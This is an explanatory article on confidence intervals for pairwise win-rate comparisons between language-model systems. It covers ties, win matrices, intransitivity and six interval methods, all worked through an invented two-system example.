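# Confidence intervals for pairwise comparisons between language-model systems

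## Background: scores, samples and confidence intervals

In a pairwise comparison, evaluators run two language-model systems on the same tests and count how often one scores better than the other. The share of comparisons that a system wins is an estimate, since a different set of equally good tests would have given a somewhat different share. A confidence interval is a range around that estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated percentage of repeated uses, usually 95%. Evaluators use these intervals to judge whether chance could explain an observed lead, and how large or small the real lead could be.

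Published rankings of language models often lack confidence intervals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (published collections of test material with a scoring rule) from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Systems, instances, tasks and metrics

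A *system* is a language model with its prompt, settings and tools, evaluated as a whole. The model alone is too narrow a unit because its score also depends on how it is run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B has two reported scores on the exam-style benchmark MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8, and attributes the gap to the software that ran the test. The paper also compares two agent programs, which let a model use tools, on one benchmark. Replacing the first with the second raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

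An *instance* is one test item, such as a question or a sentence to translate. A *metric* turns a system's answer to an instance into a number, and a *task* is a set of instances that share one metric. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, as an example. The system writes a short answer, and the metric, exact match, gives credit only when that answer equals the reference. The result serves as evidence about the broader skill of multi-step mathematical reasoning.

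A complete evaluation of N systems on T tasks records one score for every system on every instance of every task. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) call this instance-level information in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*. Averaging over each task's instances gives task-level information, a single score per system and task.

Averaging a system's scores over a task discards which instances it answered correctly, and that information matters when comparing systems. Suppose system A answers 60 of 100 instances correctly and system B answers 50. If B's 50 are all among A's 60, the systems differ on ten instances, and A is right on all ten. If they share only ten correct answers, they differ on 90 instances, with A right on 50 and B on 40. The task-level scores are the same in both cases, but the first case is much stronger evidence that A is better.

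*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published MMLU accuracies of nine models on 14,042 questions. Only the totals were public, so it had to use an unpaired test, which treats two models' results as if they came from separate sets of questions. After a correction for the 36 pairs that nine models form, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to tell from chance. A paired comparison, which matches two models' answers question by question, would probably have left fewer gaps in doubt, because some questions are hard for every model and pairing removes the effect of that shared difficulty.

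Every benchmark run produces instance-level scores, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the totals, according to the position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). Often, even the number of instances behind a score is not reported. Across the 31 reporting formats that Batzner and colleagues collected, the field for the sample size behind an uncertainty estimate was filled in for only 30% of records on average. The missing data also limits later analyses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits its statistical model to average scores because many benchmarks provide nothing more detailed. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the results, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

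### Systems X and Y

All the calculations below use one invented example. Systems X and Y answer the same five tasks, each with 100 instances. Instance-level scores are available and there are no ties, so each instance has a winner, the system with the better score.

| Task | Wins for X | Wins for Y | Share won by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 29 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 64 | 36 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 0.55 |
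| 4 | 48 | 52 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 42 | 58 | 0.42 |
| All | 280 | 220 | 0.56 |

X wins 280 of the 500 comparisons, a share of 0.56. It leads on three tasks and trails on two. Does X reliably outperform Y?

### A test set is a sample

People who compare X with Y usually want to know which system will do better on translations or questions they have yet to send, not just on these 500 instances. To connect the two, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that the questions in a test were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of questions. The test set is then a *sample*, and its average estimates the true value, which is the unobserved average over the whole super-population. For X and Y, the true value is the win probability p, the chance that X scores better than Y on a randomly drawn instance, and the estimate is 0.56.

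*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so rerunning the test would give the same scores. B's lead is still weak evidence that B is better, because a different set of questions could give different scores. If A has a 0.5 chance of being right on a randomly drawn question, its count over different sets of 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, which is much larger than the gap of two.

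The same scatter appears in real results. Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, uses public results for 129 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems. Each submission's score on all 500 problems is known, so it can stand in for the true value. When Qiu repeatedly drew 40 problems at random, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points, so a submission that solves 60% of the full set could easily score 53% or 67% on a draw of 40.

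Test sets are seldom random samples. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 17.1% used random sampling for at least part of their material, while 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so results on them are a poor guide to performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. Adding more questions of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without making the results more informative about problems with larger numbers. The interval applies to a super-population of questions like the ones in the test, and it is up to the evaluator to argue whether that is the population of interest.

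Sometimes the test set itself is the target. Wang's examples are a driving-theory test with published questions and the attempt to solve particular open problems in science. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, but a system's answers can still vary when it is given the same question twice. Wang calls this variation prediction noise, and calls the variation from drawing questions data noise. In *New Report* (February 2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on the fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy over the wider universe of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of questions, and NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An interval is therefore hard to interpret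 if its target is not stated. For X and Y the target is the broader one, though "similar instances" could mean more instances from the same five tasks or instances from tasks new to both systems.

### What 95% coverage means

*Coverage* is how often intervals from a given method contain the true value over repeated samples. If many evaluators each drew a fresh test set from the same population, ran the same two systems and computed an interval by the same rule, their estimates and intervals would differ. With 95% coverage, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain p. Qiu's draws approximated this procedure. The ordinary 95% interval, computed from 40 randomly drawn problems, contained the score on all 500 in 95% of cases.

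If the assumptions behind the calculation hold, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals computed over many repetitions of a study would contain the true value. Once the data are in, a particular interval is a pair of fixed numbers, and the true value either lies between them or does not, so the 95% is not the chance that this interval contains it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) includes reading the 95% as that chance in its list of 25 common misinterpretations.

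Suppose two entries on a leaderboard are secretly the same system, run twice with some randomness in its answers. By symmetry, the true win probability is exactly 0.5. A sound 95% method will still produce an interval that misses 0.5 in about one in twenty such comparisons. If the interval runs from 0.51 to 0.59, someone who knows the entries are the same system knows that it has zero chance of containing the true value, even though the method is working as designed.

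*The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls this error the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and attributes it to confusing what one knows before seeing the data with what one knows afterwards. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, reports that misunderstandings of confidence intervals are common in every population studied, including people with long experience and substantial education. Stating the probability that a particular interval contains the true value requires a *prior distribution*, which specifies which true values were plausible before the test. The resulting interval is a Bayesian credible interval, which differs in meaning from a confidence interval even when the two are numerically close.

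A related error is to expect a 95% interval to contain 95% of future estimates. Greenland and colleagues consider the ideal case of two independent, equally precise studies with normally distributed estimates. The first study's 95% interval contains the second study's estimate only 83% of the time, because the second estimate also varies by chance.

Greenland and colleagues interpret a single confidence interval as containing the values that are more compatible with the data than those outside it, given the assumptions. Compatibility is highest at the estimate and declines gradually, so a value just outside the interval is nearly as compatible with the data as one just inside.

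### Intervals and significance tests

If X and Y are equally good, p is 0.5. The P value of a two-sided test of equality is the probability, assuming p = 0.5, of a result at least as far from an even split, in either direction, as the one observed. The tester rejects equality if the P value is no greater than the error rate alpha, usually 0.05.

The same test works for any other candidate value of p, such as 0.52 or 0.60. The values it does not reject at level alpha make up the confidence interval with coverage 1 − alpha. A 95% interval for the win probability therefore excludes 0.5 exactly when the matching two-sided test at the 0.05 level rejects equality. If the interval and the test use different approximations, their results can conflict when 0.5 is very close to an endpoint of the interval.

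For a difference between two average scores, the value that indicates no difference is zero instead of 0.5. Miller gives an example of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, compared on three benchmarks. Dreadnought leads on two of them, by 3.1 and 2.7 percentage points, and Galleon leads on the third by 2.5, so a count of wins favours Dreadnought. The 95% intervals for Galleon's score minus Dreadnought's run from −7.2 to +1.0 and from −6.1 to +0.7 on the first two, and from +1.2 to +3.8 on the third. Only the third interval excludes zero, although Galleon's lead there is the smallest of the three.

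The other two intervals do not show that the models are equal there, because zero is only one of many values that the test did not reject. A six-point deficit for Galleon is another. An interval that excludes zero can still be imprecise. Greenland and colleagues contrast an interval from 5 to 40 with one from −5 to 10, which includes zero but is less than half as wide.

Comparing two systems requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores. A common shortcut is to check whether the intervals around their separate scores overlap, but this can miss a statistically significant difference. Greenland and colleagues give an example in which the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, although a test of the difference gives P = 0.03.

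### Why report the interval and not only the verdict

A confidence interval shows the outcome of a significance test and also gives a range for the size of the true difference. Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, argued against reporting the test outcome alone, at a time when language-processing research mostly compared systems by leaderboard rank or, at best, by a significance test. A significance test accounts for chance, which a rank ignores, but it only classifies a difference as significant or not, and with enough data even a trivial difference is significant. Readers need the size of the true difference, which Bestgen defines as the difference one would observe if the systems were compared on all the data they could process.

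Bestgen's first case study compared five systems that classify opinions in laptop reviews. One of them, BERT-SPC, beat another, MemNet, by almost 0.05 in accuracy, a statistically significant difference. The significance test alone does not show how large the improvement might be, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.013, a negligible improvement, to 0.08, a substantial one. Bestgen therefore concluded that BERT-SPC was potentially much better and that further comparisons on independent data would be welcome.

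The second study shows that significance tests can give different results when only the random seed changes. Bestgen took a system that rates the intensity of emotion in tweets, removed one component at a time, and compared the resulting versions in twenty repetitions of the same procedure with different random seeds. For three of the six comparisons, the difference was significant in between three and seven of the twenty repetitions. A researcher who ran the procedure once could have reported either result. The confidence intervals, however, did not support a difference large enough to matter in any repetition. No observed difference in these comparisons exceeded 0.018 (in correlation with the reference ratings), and no lower limit exceeded 0.007.

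A confidence interval loses its advantage over a significance test if readers check only whether it excludes zero, as Bestgen acknowledges in a footnote. Greenland and colleagues add that a 95% interval imposes the 0.05 cut-off on its readers and in that respect is as bad as a significance test. The interval is more informative when readers compare both ends with a difference that would matter in practice. For X and Y, the interval around 0.56 would exclude 0.5 whether its lower end was 0.501 or 0.54, but the two results would mean different things to a buyer for whom X costs twice as much to run.

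## What a win probability measures

X won 56% of its comparisons with Y, and that share is an estimate of the win probability p. For any two systems i and j, let S_i and S_j be their scores on the same randomly drawn instance. The win probability of i over j is

p(i,j) = P(S_i > S_j) + ½ P(S_i = S_j),

the chance that i scores better plus half the chance of a tie. (For a metric such as an error count, where lower is better, the inequality points the other way.) The two directions always sum to 1, so if p(X,Y) is 0.56, then p(Y,X) is 0.44. A value of 0.5 means an even match.

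A win probability depends on the population from which instances are drawn. X and Y answered 100 instances in each of five tasks, so every task has the same weight. If Task 1 had 1,000 instances and X still won 71% of them, X's share of all 1,400 instances would be 0.66, while the average of its shares on the five tasks would still be 0.56. The pooled share is more relevant to a user whose requests mostly resemble Task 1, and the average to one who needs all five tasks equally often.

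Some leaderboards compare models on whole tasks instead of instances. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a Stanford benchmark that covers subjects from school mathematics to law, gives each model one score per task and counts how often that score beats another model's. The win probability in this design is the chance that one model outscores another on a randomly drawn task, and a win counts the same whether the margin is one point or thirty.

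### The win matrix

The win probabilities for N systems form an N × N table called the *win matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is p(i,j). Every diagonal entry is 0.5, and p(j,i) = 1 − p(i,j), so only N(N − 1)/2 entries need to be estimated.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where people put a request to two anonymous models and choose the better response. Estimating the win matrix is one of the paper's central goals. Under its definition, a vote can take any value between 0 and 1, so a person can also express a tie or a mild preference, and each entry in the matrix is the average vote for that pair. By January 2024 the site had 243,329 conversations with 50 models, an average of about 200 for each of the 1,225 pairs. Readers of a published matrix should check its direction, since the *Chatbot Arena* entry for an ordered pair is the chance that the second model beats the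 first.

A system's mean win rate is the average of its row, excluding the diagonal. (The sum of the row is its Borda count, a score from voting theory.) Liang and colleagues ranked models by mean win rate but warned that it has no meaning in isolation, because it depends on which other models are in the comparison. For example, if X is compared only with Y and has a win probability of 0.56, its mean win rate is also 0.56. Adding a weak newcomer that X beats with probability 0.90 raises that mean to 0.73, although X has not changed and p(X,Y) is still 0.56.

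### Ties

Suppose one system wins 25 of 100 comparisons, loses 15 and ties 60. Counting each tie as half a win gives it a win rate of 0.55. Dropping the ties gives 25/40, or 0.625, which is its chance of winning given that there is a winner. *Ranking with Confidence* (Zhang, 2026) uses the probability that one item does at least as well as another, which counts each tie as a full win for both systems. By that definition the two systems score 0.85 and 0.75, so each appears to beat the other. All three conventions are in use, so a reported win rate is ambiguous unless the evaluator states how ties count.

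Draws are common in practice, making up roughly 30–40% of votes in the three Chatbot Arena datasets studied in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Tang and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 requests. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference to how often draws occurred, except in the tenth of pairings with the largest gaps, where draws were slightly rarer. A draw is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally able. In the same study, rating systems predicted later votes a little better when they ignored draws.

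Under the half-win convention, a tie means only that neither system did better on that instance, not that the two have equal ability. But the convention makes p sensitive to the number of easy questions. In the earlier example, a system that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly against a rival's 50 has a win share of 0.55. Adding 100 questions that both systems answer correctly lowers the share to 0.525. A p close to 0.5 can come from many ties or from evenly split wins and losses, and readers can distinguish the two cases if the tie rate is reported next to p.

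### Win share and mean difference

The usual alternative to the win probability is the difference between two systems' average scores. On a metric that marks each answer right or wrong, each measure determines the other. If d is the difference in accuracy, then p = 0.5 + d/2, because an instance that only one system gets right counts as a win for that system, and every other instance is a tie. A ten-point lead in accuracy always corresponds to a win probability of 0.55.

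With graded scores the measures can disagree. Systems V and W translate ten sentences, which a metric scores from 0 to 100:

| Sentences | Score of V | Score of W | V minus W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary sentences, each | 92 | 90 | +2 |
| Two difficult sentences, each | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Average over all ten | 77.6 | 80.0 | −2.4 |

System V beats system W in eight of ten comparisons, a share of 0.80, but W has the higher average because V leads by a total of 16 points in its eight wins and trails by a total of 40 in its two losses. Zhang gives a similar example with two restaurants. The one with the lower average rating (1.70 against 1.80) gives the better experience on 56% of visits, because rare exceptional evenings raise the other's average.

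The win probability uses only the order of the two scores on each instance. Rescaling the metric with a strictly increasing function g does not change it, because g(S_i) exceeds g(S_j) exactly when S_i exceeds S_j, and ties remain ties. The mean difference can change sign under such a rescaling. Squaring every score in the table and dividing by 100 preserves the 0 to 100 scale and the order of all the scores, but V's average becomes 68.5 and W's 68.0, so V now has the higher average instead of W. V's win share is still 0.80. Unless there is a reason to prefer the original scale to the squared one, the sign of the mean difference depends partly on an arbitrary choice by the metric's designers about how to space its values.

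The scoring function may differ from task to task, as long as both systems are scored with the same one on any given instance, so comparisons from tasks with unrelated metrics can be pooled. Liang and colleagues said they chose win rates because an average of different metrics is hard to interpret, whereas a count of wins makes sense even if the metrics have different units.

### When the two systems use different scales

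Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested what happens when systems do not express their outputs on a common scale. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Job | Examples | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | Detect toxic comments | 63,812 | 9 |
| SST-5 | Sort reviews into five levels of sentiment | 2,210 | 8 |
| CEval | Rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone | 488 | 6 |

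The systems were ranked both by conventional scores such as accuracy and by Bradley-Terry strengths, which summarize the pairwise results as one number per system. Ties counted as half a win.

On Jigsaw, most systems gave a probability that a comment was toxic, and the system whose value was closer to the correct label won the comparison. XGBoost gave only 0 or 1. Whenever it was right, its error was zero, so it beat a system that answered 0.97 for a toxic comment. XGBoost had the highest Bradley-Terry strength of the nine systems despite having the lowest accuracy, 0.754.

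Levtsov and Ustalov also rounded each system's outputs to 0 or 1 and entered the rounded versions alongside the originals. Rounding discards information, and for one leading system it lowered the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the values separate toxic from harmless comments, from 0.955 to 0.811. Yet the system's Bradley-Terry strength rose from 0.015 to 0.101. Because the comparisons favored extreme values, Levtsov and Ustalov recommend pairwise comparison only for systems whose output values have a similar range.

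Rounding all nine systems' outputs removed the distortion. The rank correlation between Bradley-Terry strength and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93, and XGBoost dropped to last place. Rounding also turned 88% of the comparisons into ties, because two systems that choose the same label are now indistinguishable. Accuracy on the rounded outputs ranged from 0.754 to 0.895, so the formula for right-or-wrong metrics gives the best system a win probability of only about 0.57 against the worst. The evidence from SST-5 is less clear. Levtsov and Ustalov report that extreme confidence lifted a support vector machine to the top there too, but in their published scores it leads only after rounding.

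### Rare large errors

Levtsov and Ustalov also damaged the CEval texts by appending long random strings to a random 5% of each system's outputs. They ranked the six damaged systems together with the six originals. The damage raised Llama 2's average edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn its output into the reference text, from 274 to 438. The damaged Llama 2 came ninth of the twelve by edit distance but fifth by Bradley-Terry strength, ahead of the undamaged version of LLaMA, an older model.

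The pairwise ranking barely moved because damage to 5% of a system's outputs can turn at most 5% of its comparisons from wins into losses. Its win probability against any undamaged rival therefore falls by at most 0.05, however bad the damaged outputs are. On an unbounded metric, the same damage can change the system's average score by any amount. The limit on the win probability means that one absurd score caused by a faulty reference answer has little effect, but it also hides disastrous failures on one request in twenty. Levtsov and Ustalov advise evaluators to filter out such extreme cases or to use several metrics.

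### Choosing the target

The mean difference is the right target when a point is worth the same anywhere on the metric and the total matters. For example, a company choosing a translation system for thousands of documents wants to save the most editing time in total, so W's two large leads would outweigh V's eight small ones. The win probability suits scores whose order is meaningful but whose spacing is not, such as a judge's marks out of ten. It is the only one of the two measures available when people just say which response they prefer. It is also useful to someone who wants to know which system is more likely to give the better response to their next request.

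Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, make a stronger case for counting wins. If the mean score identifies the better system and the win count does not, the better system must do worse on most instances, which they consider an odd assumption about a test. They argue that if a few hard instances matter more than the many easy ones, the test set should contain more hard instances.

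This argument works best for scores with no natural unit. It is weaker when some errors are much more serious than others. For example, a system that translates medicine leaflets may be slightly more fluent than its competitor on 99 sentences but reverse the meaning of a dosage on the hundredth. Even if the test set represents real leaflets perfectly, the average harm may matter more than how often the system wins. Filling the test set with dosage sentences would give them more influence, but p would no longer describe a typical sentence. It is then better to report the win probability with the mean difference or a separate count of serious errors.

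Peyrard and colleagues also measured how often the choice matters, using systems from before the current generation of language models. They compared the mean, the median and the Bradley-Terry model on 296 setups, each a dataset scored by one metric. The setups covered summarization, translation, image captioning and dialogue, with 18 metrics. They report that different methods picked a different best system in about 30% of setups. In their detailed results, the best system differed in 40% of setups between the mean and Bradley-Terry, and in 18% between the mean and the median. Only 9% of all pairs of systems changed order between the mean and Bradley-Terry, but a single reversal at the top is enough to change which system ranks first.

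Small test sets account for some of this disagreement, but not all of it. Several datasets had 60 instances or fewer, but even on a captioning dataset with 40,504 instances, the mean and Bradley-Terry always chose different best systems under BLEU, a word-overlap metric, though they almost always agreed under ROUGE, another overlap metric. The 30% figure should not be applied to current benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, because the mean and the win share cannot disagree about a pair there. Stanford CRFM (2025), which produces the HELM leaderboards, reported mean scores on its newer leaderboards for Arabic and for long documents.

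### Winning in a circle

Average scores always put systems in a consistent order: if A's average is above B's and B's is above C's, then A's is above C's. Win probabilities need not do so. A small change to an example by Peyrard and colleagues produces a cycle from three systems and three instances:

| System | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
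| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

B beats A on instances 1 and 2, C beats B on instances 1 and 3, and A beats C on instances 2 and 3. The win matrix, with each row showing a system's win probability against the system in the column, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Each of the three systems has a two-thirds chance of beating one rival and a one-third chance of beating the other. The systems can be ranked on any single instance, but no overall ranking fits these probabilities. The cycle appears only when the instances are combined, because each system is strong on different ones.

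A judge's preferences can also be circular on a single request. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare the responses of other models, two at a time. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of requests, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all requests and both orders of presentation, no cycles remained among 20 models, but some appeared when they presented each pair only once, in random order.

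Even without a full cycle, the preferences varied enough in strength to affect rankings. Many automatic leaderboards compare every model with one fixed baseline, and so rank models by a single column of the win matrix. Xu and colleagues got different rankings when they changed the baseline, for example from Llama-3-70B to Claude-3-Opus.

Human votes show a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examines a selection of models from Chatbot Arena's public data. GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time, but the models as a whole had no consistent order. Such inconsistency can arise by chance alone. If three systems are equally good and different people judge each pair, the three observed leads behave like coin tosses and form a cycle a quarter of the time. Before concluding that a cycle is real, an evaluator should check that each of its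 win probabilities is distinguishable from 0.5.

### Three meanings of "reliably outperforms"

Saying that X reliably outperforms Y can mean that X is better on average and its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. This requires an interval for p that lies entirely above 0.5, which even a trivial advantage can produce with enough comparisons.

A buyer deciding whether to pay more for X needs it to be better by a useful amount. This requires a threshold, preferably chosen before the test, and an interval entirely above it. If the threshold is a win probability of 0.60, X's estimate of 0.56 is too low, although the true value might not be. If the benefit depends on the size of each improvement, the threshold should apply to the mean difference instead, because a system can win more often and still have the lower average, as V did when it beat W on 80% of sentences.

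"Reliably" can also mean that X is better on most tasks. A system that wins 90% of instances on one task and 48% on each of four others has an average win probability of 0.564, slightly above X's estimate, but it trails on four of the five tasks. Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 had the highest mean win rate in their 2023 results, but other models led on several tasks, including questions about stories, medical questions and translation. X leads Y on three of five tasks. If Y had won six more instances of Task 3, X would lead on only two, though its overall share would have fallen only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.548.

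## Intervals from counted wins

X beat Y in 280 of 500 comparisons, so X's estimated win probability, p̂, is 0.56. Five of the six common methods below for turning such a count into a 95% interval give an interval entirely above 0.5. A pair of systems is *decided* if its interval excludes 0.5 and *undecided* otherwise, so whether X and Y are decided depends on the method.

All six methods assume that the comparisons are independent, meaning that the result on one instance does not change the chances of each result on another. Instances from the same task can violate this assumption, but the calculations here treat all 500 instances as independent.

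### Hoeffding's inequality

Each comparison scores 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and p̂ is the average of the n scores. Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived upper bounds on the probability that a sum of independent variables exceeds its expected value by a given amount. The version used here requires only that each score lies in a known range (0 to 1).

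The proof starts from Markov's inequality. For any positive number λ,

P(p̂ − p ≥ c) ≤ exp(−λnc) × E[exp(λn(p̂ − p))].

For independent scores between 0 and 1, the expectation on the right is at most exp(nλ²/8). The whole bound is then exp(nλ²/8 − λnc). It is smallest at λ = 4c, where it equals exp(−2nc²).

The same bound applies to estimates that are too low by at least c. Adding the two gives the two-sided form, which also appears in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*:

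P(|p̂ − p| ≥ c) ≤ 2 exp(−2nc²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to alpha and solving for c gives the half-width, the distance from the estimate to either end of the interval:

c = √(ln(2/alpha) / (2n)).

For X and Y, ln(2/0.05) is 3.689, so c = √(3.689/1000) = 0.061. The interval runs from 0.499 to 0.621 and just includes 0.5. Its coverage is at least 95% for any number of comparisons. If the win probability differs between instances, the interval is for the average.

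### The Wald and Wilson intervals

By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. For wins and losses, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Since p is unknown, the Wald interval uses p̂ in its place:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The estimated standard deviation for X and Y is 0.0222, which makes the half-width 0.044 and the interval 0.516 to 0.604.

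This calculation involves two approximations: the normal distribution and the use of p̂ to estimate the standard deviation. The second works badly when p̂ is close to 0 or 1, because the estimated standard deviation then shrinks towards zero. The interval that Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927 avoids it. With k = 1.96, the Wilson interval contains every candidate value of p that satisfies

(p̂ − p)² ≤ k² p(1 − p)/n.

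The standard deviation in this condition is the one that the candidate p itself implies. Solving the quadratic equation for p gives the two ends:

(np̂ + k²/2)/(n + k²) ± k √(np̂(1 − p̂) + k²/4)/(n + k²).

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the centre of this interval comes from adding k², or about four, imaginary observations to the data, half successes and half failures. For X and Y, this moves the centre only from 0.560 to 0.5595, and the interval is 0.516 to 0.603. A simplified version by Agresti and Coull adds two wins and two losses, then applies the Wald formula, and gives the same interval to three decimals.

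### The exact binomial interval

If the comparisons are independent, have no ties and share one win probability p, the number of wins follows a binomial distribution. In 1934 Clopper and Pearson built an interval directly from that distribution. Its lower end is the value of p at which 280 or more wins would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the value at which 280 or fewer wins would have that probability. For X and Y, the interval runs from 0.515 to 0.604.

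The method is called "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Its coverage is at least 95% for every p and n, but usually higher, because wins come in whole numbers. Suppose two evenly matched systems meet ten times. A result of 9–1 or more extreme, in either direction, has a probability of 2.1%, and a result of 8–2 or more extreme has a probability of 10.9%. No cut-off gives exactly 5%, so the method uses the stricter cut-off of 9–1, and its interval covers the true value 97.9% of the time.

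### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates the drawing of new test sets by sampling repeatedly from the instances at hand. The paired version keeps both systems' scores on an instance together:

1. List the 500 instances, each with X's score and Y's score.
2. Draw 500 instances at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some instances will appear more than once and others not at all.
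3. Calculate the share that X wins in this new set, counting a tie as half a win.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), which describes software for large evaluations, gives 1,000 repetitions as an example.
5. Sort the 1,000 shares. The 25th and the 975th are the ends of the 95% interval.

Drawing X's and Y's scores separately would match their answers to different instances and lose the benefit of pairing.

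With only wins and losses, the bootstrap interval can be calculated without resampling. The number of wins in a resample follows a binomial distribution with 500 draws and a win probability of 0.56. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 258 and 302 wins, so the interval is 0.516 to 0.604, the same as Wald's. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics that have no simple formula. It assumes that the sample resembles the population, which is risky when the sample is small.

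### A Bayesian interval from the beta distribution

A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior distribution for p. A common choice is the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which all values between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After w wins and l losses, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l). For X and Y this is Beta(281, 221), and its middle 95% runs from 0.516 to 0.603.

This is a credible interval, so given the prior, p has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The same distribution gives a probability of 0.996 that p is above 0.5.

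The six results for 280 wins in 500 are:

| Method | 95% interval | Assumptions besides independence |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.499 to 0.621 | Scores between 0 and 1 |
| Wald | 0.516 to 0.604 | Normal approximation, standard deviation estimated from p̂ |
| Wilson | 0.516 to 0.603 | Normal approximation |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0.515 to 0.604 | One win probability, no ties |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.516 to 0.604 | Sample resembles the population |
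| Beta, uniform prior | 0.516 to 0.603 | One win probability, no ties, and the prior |

### Why Hoeffding's interval leaves the pair undecided

If X and Y were equally good, the binomial probability of a split at least as uneven as 280 to 220, in either direction, would be about 0.008. Hoeffding's inequality gives only an upper bound of 2 exp(−2 × 500 × 0.06²) = 0.055 on this probability. That is just above 0.05, so the Hoeffding interval includes 0.5. X needs at least 272 wins out of 500 for the Wald or Wilson interval to lie entirely above 0.5, 273 for the exact interval and 281 for Hoeffding's.

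The extra width comes from the loose bound on the probability of large errors. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have, ¼, which is the actual variance for an evenly matched pair without ties. Even for such a pair, the probability of an error of at least 1.96 standard deviations is about 0.05, but the inequality only limits it to 0.29. As a result, the nominal 95% interval has a coverage of about 99.4% for evenly matched systems with 500 comparisons. *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004) reports that Hoeffding's bounds remained unimproved until 1995, when Talagrand added "missing factors" to two of the theorems.

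For plain wins and losses with one win probability, Hoeffding's interval is no safer than the exact interval, since both guarantee at least 95% coverage at every sample size. Hoeffding's interval leaves the comparison of X and Y undecided because its bound is loose, not because the other methods are overconfident. It is more useful when scores can take values between 0 and 1, because the exact method does not apply to them.

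### The formula published by Himmi and colleagues

Himmi and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to identify the pairs of systems that a benchmark can separate. Their half-width is

c = √(−ln δ / (2z)),

where z is the number of comparisons between the two systems. If 0.5 lies outside the interval p̂ ± c, they conclude that one system is better with high probability.

Substituting this c into exp(−2zc²) gives δ, so the formula comes from the one-sided bound. But the true value can lie beyond either end of the interval. Each of these errors has a probability of at most δ, so the inequality guarantees only that their total probability is at most 2δ.

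For X and Y, δ = 0.05 gives c = √(2.996/1000) = 0.055 and an interval of 0.505 to 0.615. The data are the same and the method is still Hoeffding's, but the pair is now decided because the guaranteed coverage has dropped from 95% to 90%. Replacing δ with alpha/2 restores the two-sided formula, and the pair is undecided again.

The one-sided bound suits an evaluator who decides before the test to ask only whether X is better than Y. That evaluator can report with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.505, but has no upper limit to report. Himmi and colleagues' rule can declare either system the winner, so it needs the two-sided bound.

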